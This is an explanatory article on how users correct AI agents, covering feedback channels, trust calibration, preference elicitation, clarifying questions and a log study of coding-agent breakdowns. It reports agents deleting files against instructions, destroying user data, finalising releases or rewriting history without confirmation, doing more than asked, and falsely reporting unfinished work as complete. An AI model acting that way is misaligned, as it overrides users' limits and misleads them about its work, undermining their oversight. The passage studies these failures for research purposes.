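# User trust and effort in correcting AI agents

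## What steering an agent involves, and what trust means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools over several steps to do things such as edit files, send mail or book travel, whereas a chatbot only answers. Users tell the agent how they want work done, check the results, and correct mistakes. How much they keep checking depends partly on how much they trust the agent, and that trust depends on how earlier jobs went.

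In an invented example, a woman keeps ten years of household papers in one folder. She asks an agent to sort them by year and not to delete anything without asking her. The agent lists the files, opens some to find their dates, creates folders, moves everything into place and reports that the job is complete. The files are sorted correctly, but the agent has also deleted eleven that looked like duplicates, including the signed copy of a lease. She replies that she had told it to ask first, and tells it to restore the files and ask from now on. It restores them from the computer's bin. A week later she wants her photographs sorted, and she has to decide whether to check the folder afterwards or accept the agent's report without checking.

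Her first message and everything the agent did in response make up one turn. Her complaint began a second turn. Both turns belong to the same session, which is one continuous exchange between a user and an agent. The photographs a week later belong to a new session. Her rule about deleting is a standing instruction, which means she expects it to hold for later actions, not only the next one. It might not cover the photographs, which would probably surprise her.

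In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) list four properties and expect a system that works as an agent to have at least some of them. The user and the system divide up who decides what, and when. The system acts in an environment instead of only producing text. It works through many steps, alternating between reasoning and action. The user needs to supervise the work and correct it as it happens. Supervision matters because an agent's mistake can result in a missing lease rather than just a bad paragraph. Shome and her co-authors add that some products sold as "AI agents" may have none of these properties.

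### What each kind of feedback changes

When a user steers an agent, the change takes effect in the current session, stored memory, enforced settings, or the model's weights. Most users never see which, but where the change takes effect determines whether the agent will, for example, ask before deleting a photograph.

The weights are the least likely to change. An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, and the weights are the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The developer sets them in training. During a session, the computer normally uses the weights to calculate each response without changing them. When the woman complains about the deleted files, her complaint is added to the text used in the next calculation, and the output changes because the input changed. Changing the weights takes a separate training run, usually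 on many examples, after which the developer releases a new version. This separation also has a practical purpose, because one set of weights typically serves many customers, and changing them in response to one person's complaint would alter how other customers' agents behave.

The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at one time. Anthropic, the developer of the coding agent Claude Code, describes it as the working memory of a session. In Claude Code it holds the conversation so far, the contents of files the agent has opened, the output of commands, the user's instruction files and the product's system instructions. When a long session fills the window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code,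 but it may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. So a rule that a user typed in the morning can be missing from the model's input by the afternoon, even though nobody withdrew it. A new session starts with none of the earlier conversation.

Stored memory is text that the software keeps outside the session and loads later. AAIF's *Agent memory* notes that several products, including Claude Code, keep it in ordinary files. Enforced settings instead work through the program around the model, which Anthropic calls the harness. To delete a file, for example, the model must request a tool, and the harness carries out the request. Because every action passes through the harness, it can refuse an action or stop to ask the user, whatever text the model has produced.

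The table sets the main channels against these four places. The details follow Claude Code, and other agents differ in some of them.

| What the user does | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a request | The current session | Until the session ends or compaction drops the detail |
| Writes an instruction file | Stored memory | Until someone edits the file |
| Corrects the agent in conversation | The current session, and stored memory if the agent or the user saves a note | As long as the session, or as long as the note |
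| Edits the output directly | The work itself, and the current session if the software reports the edit to the agent | The edit stays in the file; the agent may carry nothing over |
| Interrupts the agent | The current turn | Until the agent resumes |
| Answers a permission prompt | One action, or enforced settings if the user makes a rule of the answer | One action, or until someone changes the rule |
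| Rates a response for the developer | Nothing in the session; possibly the weights of a later model | From the release of that model, if at all |

Most steering happens in the request, which developers often refine as they go. An instruction file holds instructions the user would otherwise have to repeat. In Claude Code, this is a plain text file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends adding to it when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user types a correction that she also typed last session.

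Anthropic describes such a file as "context, not enforced configuration", though it is easy to mistake for configuration. The harness adds the file's contents to the context window as a message, and the model usually follows them, but strict compliance isn't guaranteed. The model follows vague instructions less reliably ("format code nicely" works less well than "use 2-space indentation"), and if two rules contradict each other, it may follow either one. Claude Code also keeps notes that the agent writes from the user's corrections and preferences, which the model likewise takes into account but isn't guaranteed to follow.

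The woman could record her rule in two ways. She could write "ask before deleting anything" in an instruction file. That covers every kind of deletion, but the model may fail to follow it. Or she could set a permission rule that makes the harness pause for her approval whenever the agent tries to run the delete command. The harness applies that rule every time, but the rule matches a tool's name and a pattern in its arguments, so it catches only the commands she anticipated. If the agent runs a script that deletes files, the rule may not match. Neither option does everything she meant, so it seems sensible to use both for anything she must not lose.

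A permission prompt is a request from the harness for the user's approval before an action. In Claude Code's manual mode, prompts appear before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Users can turn most of them off. One mode lets the agent edit files without asking, and another, auto mode, has a separate model review most actions and block the risky ones. Anthropic notes that in recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode. Auto-approval is any setting that lets an agent act without asking permission for each step. It saves the user clicks but removes the chance to reject an action before the agent takes it.

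An interruption stops the agent before its turn is finished. In Claude Code, pressing the escape key cancels the running action, and the agent waits. This prevents further damage but doesn't tell the agent why it was stopped, so the user has to explain why in a message. The user can also send a message without stopping the agent, which reads it after its current actions finish and adjusts before the next step.

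A direct edit gives the agent even less explanation. The woman can fix one misfiled letter by moving it herself. If she changes the contents of a file that the agent has read, Claude Code adds a note to the conversation that the file has changed. The note does not include her reasons, so the model may or may not infer a preference from the change. She also can't count on undoing everything afterwards. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, and she can restore that copy, but according to the Anthropic glossary, this generally does not reverse what a shell command did to the file. If a shell command deleted the lease, she would have to recover it from the bin or a backup.

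Ratings are the feedback channel that users are most likely to misunderstand. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a response send a rating to the developer, not to the agent, so pressing thumbs-down without typing anything doesn't change the current session. The developer may later use the rating, along with many others, to train a new model, if its policies and the user's privacy settings allow it. Any one rating then has too little effect for the user to notice.

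### Trust, reliance and calibration

The woman with the photographs has corrected the agent once and cannot be sure that the correction still applies. What she does next depends partly on trust, which researchers have defined in several ways. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on how people work with automation such as autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. They found that some authors define trust as an expectation, some as a willingness to be vulnerable, and some as the risky position a person ends up in. They define it as a person's attitude that an agent, whether human or machine, will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is how the user acts on that attitude, for example by delegating a task, accepting a result or leaving work unchecked.

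Lee and See take the order of events from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. The woman believes that the agent broke her rule. Her attitude is that it may well do so again, and her intention is to check the photographs. She may still not check them, and a log would show only whether she did.

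*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as how confident a user is in an agent and how willing they are to rely on it, which combines attitude with intention. This is a natural choice for people who build agents, because they need users to be willing to delegate. Lee and See had already argued against combining the two, because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do, so a measure that includes intention can change when trust has not. Their objection seems right when the aim is to find out why someone stopped checking an agent's work.

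Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Calibrated trust need not be high. If an agent breaks a rule about deletion in one session out of ten, and the user expects roughly that, her trust is calibrated, even though it would be unwise to let the agent work unsupervised on files she hasn't backed up. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

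A single level of trust in an agent is often too coarse. Lee and See use the term specificity for how closely trust attaches to a particular function, or to the system's state at a particular time. The woman might reasonably trust the agent to read dates but not to handle deletions. If she applies one level of trust to both, she will check the dates too much or the deletions too little. Trust also rests on different kinds of information: what the automation achieves, how it operates, and what its designers built it for. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. A user can get a correct result and still trust the agent less because of how it got there. In the invented case, the papers ended up under the right years, but the way the agent did the task gave the woman cause for doubt.

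### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it on a scale, and reliance by watching what people do. The two measures can differ even when no one is dishonest or confused.

Suppose the woman rates her trust in the agent at two out of seven, but there are four thousand photographs and her train leaves in twenty minutes, so she doesn't check its work. Or suppose she rates it at six out of seven, but the folder holds the only pictures of her late father, so she looks at every one. Anyone who judged her trust from her behaviour would get both cases backwards. Lee and See list factors that come between attitude and action, including workload, perceived risk, available time and the effort of engaging the automation. People may also leave a capable system unused because setting it up takes longer than the job. Somebody who is confident that she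 can sort photographs better herself may do so even if she thinks well of the agent.

This makes unchecked work hard to interpret. It may reflect overtrust, or it may be a reasonable choice if checking is more trouble than the occasional mistake. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how often the agent fails and how much harm a failure does, and a log of accepted results contains neither figure.

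The agent has the same difficulty, since it has no direct access to the user's attitude. Oh and colleagues suggest using intervention depth, which is how far an agent goes unasked, as a behavioural sign. The agent can prepare material, suggest a change for review, or carry the change out. In their example, a developer lets an agent edit test code on its own but reviews its changes to the application. If the developer starts reviewing the test edits too, after repeated errors, they say this may signal reduced trust. They want the sign read together with the user's preferences, the task and the history. A new company policy could produce the same change in behaviour.

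Behaviour also affects trust. Lee and See argue that people usually have to rely on automation before their trust in it can grow, because otherwise they see little of how it performs. Someone who gives up on an agent after one bad session gets no evidence that it has improved. People may also monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep rising even when it occasionally fails. How much a user can see before relying on an agent depends on the kind of automation. She can inspect a list of proposed deletions without depending on it, but if the agent deletes directly, she can't see how it performs until she has already relied on it.

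Steering an agent is a cycle. The user says how she wants the work done, and the agent acts, sometimes departing from her instructions. She may then check the result and correct the problems she finds. Her corrections may or may not carry over into later work. What she sees of this process raises or lowers her trust in the agent. That trust, along with how much time she has and what she stands to lose, affects how closely she checks the next job.

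## How users tell agents what they want

A request to an agent nearly always leaves something out. The woman with the household papers asked for folders by year and told the agent not to delete anything unless told to, but she didn't say where to file a letter written in 2019 about a 2017 tax bill. The case probably never occurred to her. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if it had come to mind.

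Sometimes a user knows what she wants but can't easily write it down. Other times she has no preference until she sees a result. For example, she may learn that she dislikes crowded slides only after seeing some. A more careful first message can help when she already knows what she wants, but it can't do much about a preference that doesn't exist yet.

### What new users ran into

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people try two commercial agents that can operate a web browser, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most participants often used chatbots and similar tools, but none had used an agent before. In a one-hour session, each person thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

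Many users didn't know how much to write. Some wrote a long first prompt to prevent mistakes. Others gave only the first step, planning to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Even people who knew what they wanted had trouble explaining it. Many of those planning holidays wanted to pick the flights themselves because their criteria (stops, time of day, frequent flyer miles) depended on one another and were hard to write as instructions. People working on slides wanted "better images" or less text, and would rather have edited the slide than explained what was wrong with it.

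The agents did little to find out these preferences. One participant complained that the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool. Another, who didn't already know about bats, asked for slides about them and received a series of pictures with hardly any text, which would suit a speaker who knew the subject.

Participants also found it hard to redirect an agent while it was working, and asked for a pause or stop button. Manus accepted new messages during a task, but some people hesitated to send them for fear of derailing it, and several thought it quicker to start again than to ask for a small edit. When Operator asked one user to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, the user thought it was handing the job back.

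Shome and colleagues group the difficulties into five barriers:

- Users' ideas of what an agent can do don't match what it does.
- Agents presume trust, for example by asking for passwords before they have produced anything.
- Agents don't adapt to how closely a person wants to be involved.
- Agents produce more text than people can follow, and users find it laborious to explain themselves in return.
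- Agents are poor at recognising when they are stuck or have done bad work.

The barriers are plausible, but it is harder to tell how common they are. The researchers chose simple tasks, and participants generally completed them and liked the products, giving them average usability scores of about 70 to 91 out of 100. Some of the confusion would presumably fade with practice.

### Filling in the request as the work goes on

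People who use these tools heavily also supply many of their requirements late. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers worked with Cursor or GitHub Copilot, AI assistants built into code editors. A tool saved the chats automatically, and the developers published them on GitHub with their projects. A language model sorted the 74,998 user messages by purpose. Its average F1 score was 0.80 (1 is a perfect match) on 400 messages that two researchers had labelled by hand.

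Only 5.86% of the messages asked for something new. Another 24.84% asked for changes to existing or half-finished code, and 7.21% redirected the assistant after it had produced code that ran but didn't do what the developer meant. (One message can have several purposes.) A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer, and some, such as "Nope, still gray", make sense only with the conversation before them. Tang and colleagues call this pattern progressive specification, in which developers look at the output and respond with their next requirement. Developers had some of these requirements in mind from the start and added others because their goal or another part of the system had changed.

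Users did more of the setup in their opening messages, which averaged 1,003 characters against 499 for later ones. They also asked for new code about four times as often in opening messages. Rules about the assistant's conduct, such as an order to analyse the code without modifying it, were spread more evenly, appearing in 7.46% of opening messages and 5.90% of later ones. Because there were far more later messages, roughly four in five of the messages containing such rules came after work had begun.

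The study is weaker evidence that first requests were incomplete. A developer who writes a flawless specification and then asks for ten small improvements produces much the same proportions as one who starts with a vague request, and a fully specified change to old code also counts as a modification. The redirections are better evidence because the developer wanted something and didn't get it. However, some of them followed clear requests that the assistant failed to carry out.

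The sample also leans towards enthusiasts. Two thirds of the projects had a single contributor. The researchers left out command-line agents, such as Claude Code, which work for longer between messages. This matters because adding requirements one at a time takes little effort when each reply is short, but takes more the more an agent does before the user sees anything.

Some developers had the assistant write a plan first and then build from it. But the assistant writes that plan from the same incomplete request, so the developer has to check that the plan matches what she meant and then that the code follows the plan.

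### Stating a preference or showing it

If people struggle to describe what they want, an agent might learn more from their choices. Ellis and Huang tested this with lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. Of the 296 who finished, they excluded six for useless instructions and 23 for pasting text into theirs, leaving 267.

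Each subject made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They could look back at their earlier choices while writing, and they spent at least a minute on the page. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers set up two agents for each subject, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 earlier choices, and the other received only the written instructions. Each agent predicted the 13 new choices, and its match rate is the share it got right. Subjects had a reason to take care because their bonus could depend on a lottery that one of the agents picked for them.

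The agent given the subject's past choices matched 74% of the new decisions, and the agent given written instructions matched 71%, a statistically reliable but not large difference. An agent with no information about the subject matched 65%, so the instructions added about six points and the choices about nine. An agent given just two past choices did as well as the one given instructions if the choices came from the more revealing pairs of lotteries. When one lottery in each pair was obviously better, an agent given two choices matched only 68%.

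Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to wording. They had Claude write instructions from each subject's 13 choices, under the same directions the subjects had received. An agent using Claude's instructions reached 73%, which was not statistically different from the result with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' 239. So text can convey the information, but it's less certain that the subjects had it in mind and failed to express it. Claude worked out a pattern from the choices, while some subjects may never have looked for one, or may not have wanted to write 1,500 characters for a bonus of a few dollars. How well the instructions worked also depended on which model wrote them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main comparison held, but GPT's instructions did no better than the subjects' own.

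Choices had the greatest advantage over written instructions among people whose preferences are hard to summarise. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. This violates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, because the second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Subjects could show up to four reversals of this general kind. Each additional reversal was associated with a fall in the match rate of 4.1 points for written instructions and 2.6 points for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences have more parts to describe, and that a person can act on all of them at once without naming any.

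Choices were a better guide than instructions for 46% of subjects, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects were bad at knowing which worked better for them. When asked to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, a rate indistinguishable from chance.

A lottery experiment isolates the difficulty of putting a preference into words, because everything relevant is on the screen, the participant has just made 13 similar decisions, and the agent can carry out either option without error. If instructions lose information even under these conditions, they probably lose at least as much when a user asks an agent to sort files or book travel.

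The experiment doesn't show that an agent at work should rely on a user's past choices. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, but an agent's next job may not resemble its last. Choices between two acceptable options also don't reveal what a person would never allow. The woman could sort papers by hand for years without revealing her rule about deletion, though she can state it in one sentence. Subjects also couldn't correct the agent partway through, whereas the developers in Tang's logs conveyed much of what they wanted through such corrections.

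An agent will often have both a user's instructions and a record of their past choices, and the two may conflict. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both and looked at cases where they did. The agent followed the instructions 67% of the time with Claude and 49% of the time with GPT-5.4. Products built on different models could therefore treat the same instructions and history quite differently.

### When an agent should ask

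When a user's instructions leave a gap, an agent can ask a question, which takes the user's attention now, or guess, which may require a correction later. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is wrong, *C* the effort of correcting it, and *q* the effort of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile when *pC* is greater than *q*. If the agent has a one in five chance of guessing wrong and a correction would take ten minutes, guessing leads to two minutes of correction on average, so a question that takes thirty seconds to answer is worthwhile. If a wrong guess would destroy the only signed copy of a lease, even slight doubt justifies a question. This reasoning holds if the user knows the answer and would notice a wrong guess.

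An agent given a vague query can take a middle course by stating an assumption and going ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on agents that carry out long research tasks, distinguishes this response from asking the user and from showing no sign of having noticed the vagueness. Stating an assumption doesn't interrupt the user and gives them something definite to check, but it doesn't save the work if the assumption was wrong.

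How much an agent loses by guessing depends on what is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed details from the instructions for tasks that agents could already do, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tool-use tasks, five models solved 87% to 100% with full instructions and 45% to 61% with one detail removed. Letting the agent question a simulated user recovered 11 to 32 percentage points. With two details missing, success fell to around 40%, and questions recovered 27 to 42 points. The simulated user was another language model that held the missing details and answered at once, which real users often can't do. In a further test with one model, vague wording could do more damage than leaving the detail out. An agent told to use "the file" often picked one confidently, whereas a missing phrase was sometimes easier to notice.

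Pu and colleagues sort missing information into the goal (what to produce), the input (which data or system to use), constraints (rules and limits) and context. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a subset of the same tasks to find out when an answer stops being useful. They switched off the agent's ability to ask questions and supplied the missing detail themselves at a set point in the run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

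| When the agent got the detail | Goal missing, tool-use tasks | Input missing, tool-use tasks | Goal missing, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 | 83 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 | 86 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 |
| 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 |

On the tool-use tasks, an agent needs to know the goal almost immediately, since everything it does afterwards depends on it. A missing data source matters less at first, because the agent can look around and sometimes find it. The figures in Gulati and colleagues' paper don't support the claim in its abstract that any clarification past the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In code repair, a late answer still helped a good deal, and the clearest case of harm is the 25% for input that arrived near the end. The groups are small (18 to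 28 combinations of task and model), so single figures in the table could easily shift.

When the same researchers let agents ask questions freely in 300 sessions of simulated office work, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through, which is usually late for a question about the goal. These models are about a year old. GPT-5.2 asked questions in more of its sessions than Claude but completed fewer, 3% compared with 11%, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

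Clarifying questions seem to help least when a constraint is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to such questions would raise task completion by about 15 percentage points where the goal was unclear. Where a constraint was unclear, they would raise completion by 1.2 points and compliance with the constraint by 4.5. Users may therefore not be able to rely on an agent's questions to bring out limits they forgot to mention.

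Agents can also ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies software tasks, warns that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), one configuration built on Claude Sonnet 5 produced correct formal specifications less often after a stage that allowed up to ten questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when unsure either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They propose training a model with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a question whose answer makes the correct result more likely.

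The most encouraging results come from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), whose agent roughly compares *pC* with *q*. The agent simulates how much better it would do after asking, subtracts a penalty for asking, and allows for the chance that the user will correct it if it acts without asking. It satisfied 56% to 59% of user preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. It also beat a version that always asked by around six points.

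### What a question does to the user's checking

These tests measure what the agent does with an answer, but a question may also affect the person who answers it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or a flat, with a list of firm requirements. Half received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and their recommendation respected the answers. In both groups, two of each person's three recommendations broke one requirement. For example, someone who had said they would install the lock themselves might be offered a self-install lock that would arrive in two weeks, when the requirements called for installation within one.

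People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged (60% against 46%). Some of that is reasonable, since their recommendations fitted them better and they accepted more of the sound ones (76% against 61%). But they also accepted more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%). They accepted faulty recommendations more often when a question had covered the part of the decision with the fault (60%) than when the fault lay elsewhere (43%). Ratings of general trust did not differ between the two groups.

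Zheng and colleagues think that answering questions makes people feel that the assistant has understood them, even on things it never asked about. Their assistant only made recommendations, so the result may not carry over to agents that act. If it does, a question that makes the agent less likely to guess wrong on one point also makes the user less likely to notice when the agent breaks a related rule, and *q* doesn't account for this drawback.

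## How agents depart from stated instructions

Zheng and colleagues planted the faults in their experiment, so it can't show how often agents break a stated requirement in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures in 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, drawn from 1,639 repositories (project folders that keep a history of changes). They found 16,118 visible breakdowns, which are departures from what the user said or meant that show in the log because the user objected.

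The team includes most of the researchers behind *Programming by Chat*, and 14,789 of the sessions come from the same chat-saving tool, so the two studies share some data. This study also includes command-line agents, which the earlier one did not. Most of the command-line sessions come from a second collection, SWE-chat, which adds 5,785 sessions that developers had also chosen to make public.

Counting only the failures users objected to misses many others. If the woman with the household papers had never looked for the lease, or had restored the file herself without complaining, the log of her session would contain no breakdown. Tang and colleagues expect silent repairs to hide small coding errors more than broken rules, because developers can fix a small error in the editor but tend to complain about a broken rule.

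### How the researchers found breakdowns

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the sessions in three passes. In the first, it read each session as a whole, because a complaint may make sense only alongside an instruction from several messages earlier. The researchers cut the middle out of very long agent responses but kept everything the user wrote. The model produced 29,896 candidates in this pass, each with a description and quotes from the supporting messages.

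The second pass checked whether the quoted messages supported each description, and kept 53.9% of the candidates. It rejected the others for two main reasons. In some, GPT-5.4 had applied its own standards and criticised the agent for something the developer hadn't complained about, such as not asking first. More often, the criticism depended on information that wasn't in the log. For example, GPT-5.4 might criticise the agent for skipping work that the agent may have done outside the recorded chat.

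The normal filter removed almost half the candidates. A looser filter kept 74% of them in a trial, but when the researchers read 30 of the extra records, 27 were false. Two people read 200 records that had passed the normal filter and judged 93% of them genuine. They also rated 30 sessions for missed breakdowns, on a scale where 2 meant the process had caught every one, and the average was 1.77.

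In the third pass, GPT-5.4 labelled each breakdown by form, cause, damage and resolution. The researchers compared its labels for 100 records with labels that two of them had agreed on. GPT-5.4 matched them on form 84% of the time, on cause 72% and on severity of damage 64%. Before discussing the records, the two researchers had themselves agreed on cause in only 65% of them and on severity in 71%. The figures on form are therefore more reliable than those on cause or severity.

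### The forms that breakdowns take

The labels sort breakdowns into seven forms. About 30% of breakdowns have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Form | What the agent does | All | Command line | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 49.49% | 32.26% |
| Misread intent | Acts on a wrong reading of the request | 26.95% | 24.31% | 28.39% |
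| False report | Misstates the status of its own work | 22.58% | 26.66% | 20.36% |
| Faulty code | Writes code that doesn't work | 17.82% | 8.49% | 22.89% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misjudges the technical problem | 11.56% | 9.30% | 12.78% |
| Overreach | Does more than the user asked | 10.20% | 7.80% | 11.50% |
| Failed command | Issues a command that can't run properly | 2.87% | 4.32% | 2.09% |

Many constraint violations concern how the agent works. Developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark tasks as done only after approval, but the agents did not change their behavior. Other violations concern what the agent produces. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column be empty, but the agent produced a full procedure for migrating the database.

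In the worst example, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's changes to the cloud settings destroyed existing user data. After the developer complained angrily, the agent prepared changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. GPT-5.4 labelled this a constraint violation, although it described the limit as one the agent should have inferred once the loss was visible. So the category seems to include some limits that users considered too obvious to state, as well as rules they had written down.

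Misread intent usually begins with a request that has more than one reasonable meaning. A developer asked whether a web page could be paginated, and the agent made it load more items as the reader scrolled, so the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. Overreach often begins with a misreading too. In another case, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the proportions of the presentation, but the developer wanted every slide in wide landscape. This was overreach rather than a constraint violation because the developer had set no rule against changing the slides. The deletions by the woman's agent would also have been overreach if she had never told it to ask before deleting.

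False reports matter most to someone deciding whether to check an agent's work. One developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place, but the developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column. In 27.56% of false reports, the agent also broke a constraint, for example by saying it had met a condition when it hadn't. The logs don't show that the agents were trying to deceive anyone. Many had apparently treated unfinished or untested work as finished.

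The remaining forms are faulty code, wrong diagnoses and failed commands, which are more familiar from ordinary software work. In one case, an agent added a test that expected the year 1961 from a function that returned 1936. In another, an agent blamed outdated settings for an error and told the developer that the files named in the error message no longer existed, but they did exist and the error came back. In a third, a command failed because an agent joined two instructions with a symbol that the developer's version of the terminal program didn't accept.

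Command-line agents broke rules less often per message than agents in editors, although constraint violations made up a larger share of their breakdowns. Sessions in editors had about 13.2 breakdowns per 100 user messages, compared with 5.1 on the command line. (Both rates are far below the 41% of turns in which SWE-chat counted pushback, presumably because its measure is much looser.) Applying the shares in the table gives roughly four constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and two and a half on the command line. But one message to a command-line agent often sets off more work, so the rate for a given amount of work could still be higher. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks. Among sessions saved by the same tool, constraint violations still made up a larger share on the command line, at 44.75%.

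### Why clear instructions fail

Tang and colleagues attribute 15.36% of all breakdowns to vague requests. Among breakdowns in which the agent misread the user's intent, the share is 44.10%. Better wording or a question from the agent could help prevent such breakdowns.

Vague instructions seem to explain few of the constraint violations. GPT-5.4 labelled 73.68% of them "instruction-following failure", meaning that the agent had clearly received the instruction and didn't follow it. This is also the most common cause overall, at 36.49%. GPT-5.4 used the label only when nothing more specific fitted, so the label rules out unclear wording but doesn't identify the actual cause. In such cases, rewriting "ask before deleting anything" more carefully is unlikely to help much. A permission rule should help more, provided that it matches the command.

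Lost context accounts for 4.30% of breakdowns. In these cases, the agent followed a decision for a while and then stopped, for example by returning to an earlier page design or deleting something the developer had asked to keep. Compaction could produce this pattern, though a chat log doesn't necessarily show whether compaction occurred. Writing the decision in an instruction file should help.

Sometimes the agent's usual way of working overrides what the user asked for. One developer wanted a script with as little code as possible, but the agent added checks for unusual input even though the data had already passed validation. Another agent refused to use a model the developer had available because the agent's knowledge was out of date. Such defaults account for 2.44% of all breakdowns and 4.91% of constraint violations. They are often good practice, which may make them harder to notice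 until they conflict with what a user wants.

Agents also caused 11.11% of breakdowns by acting before they had gathered enough information about the project, and 9.47% by widening the task. GPT-5.4 couldn't determine a cause from the log for 26.85% of breakdowns, including about half of those involving faulty code and half of those involving false reports. The explanation for these two kinds usually lay in files or program states that the chat didn't record.

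The labeller matched the researchers on cause only 72% of the time, so the smaller figures could be well off. It seems safe to say that most rule-breaking happened despite clear instructions. It is much less certain that lost context is more common than overriding defaults.

### What breakdowns cost and how they end

GPT-5.4 labelled the severity of 90.50% of the 16,118 breakdowns as a loss of effort or trust only, meaning that the developer had to redirect or recheck the work but the log showed no damage to the project or its surroundings. The researchers did not measure trust and had no ratings from the developers, so the label can't show whether anybody trusted the agent less afterwards. Severity was the label that GPT-5.4 got wrong most often. When the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 sessions, it found a similar number of breakdowns, but the two models often differed on whether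 a breakdown had caused easily reversed damage or none.

The log showed damage in 1,372 breakdowns, or 8.51%. About three quarters of this damage was to code or the task at hand; for example, a program no longer ran. Another 18.51% affected the wider project. In one case, an agent put the wrong page on a live website. On the command line, 7.82% of the damage reached outside systems, compared with 1.60% in editors. This makes sense because command-line agents more often publish software or call online services.

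Only 11 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Eleven cases are too few to say much about which systems are most at risk. The logs would also not include damage discovered after the session ended.

Tang and colleagues warn against taking the small amount of damage as proof that the agents are safe. Developers were reading the output and objecting, which sometimes stopped a mistake before it spread. Their point seems right, though the study doesn't show how much more damage there would have been if the developers hadn't objected.

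The log showed a resolution for only 1,504 breakdowns, or 9.33%. The outcome of the other 90.67% is unknown, though many of those problems may have been solved, because people report a failure more readily than they confirm a fix. Among the 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% of cases, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Recorded fixes after pushback therefore account for about 8.5% of all breakdowns.

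If an agent repairs an error before the user sees it, the user normally doesn't object, so there is no visible breakdown. The 2.99% figure therefore doesn't show that agents rarely fix their own mistakes. Agents did better with failed commands, correcting about a fifth of the resolved cases themselves. Terminals usually return an error message, which gives the agent direct evidence of the failure, but no such message appears when an agent breaks an instruction about when to ask for approval.

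### Breakdowns in later sessions

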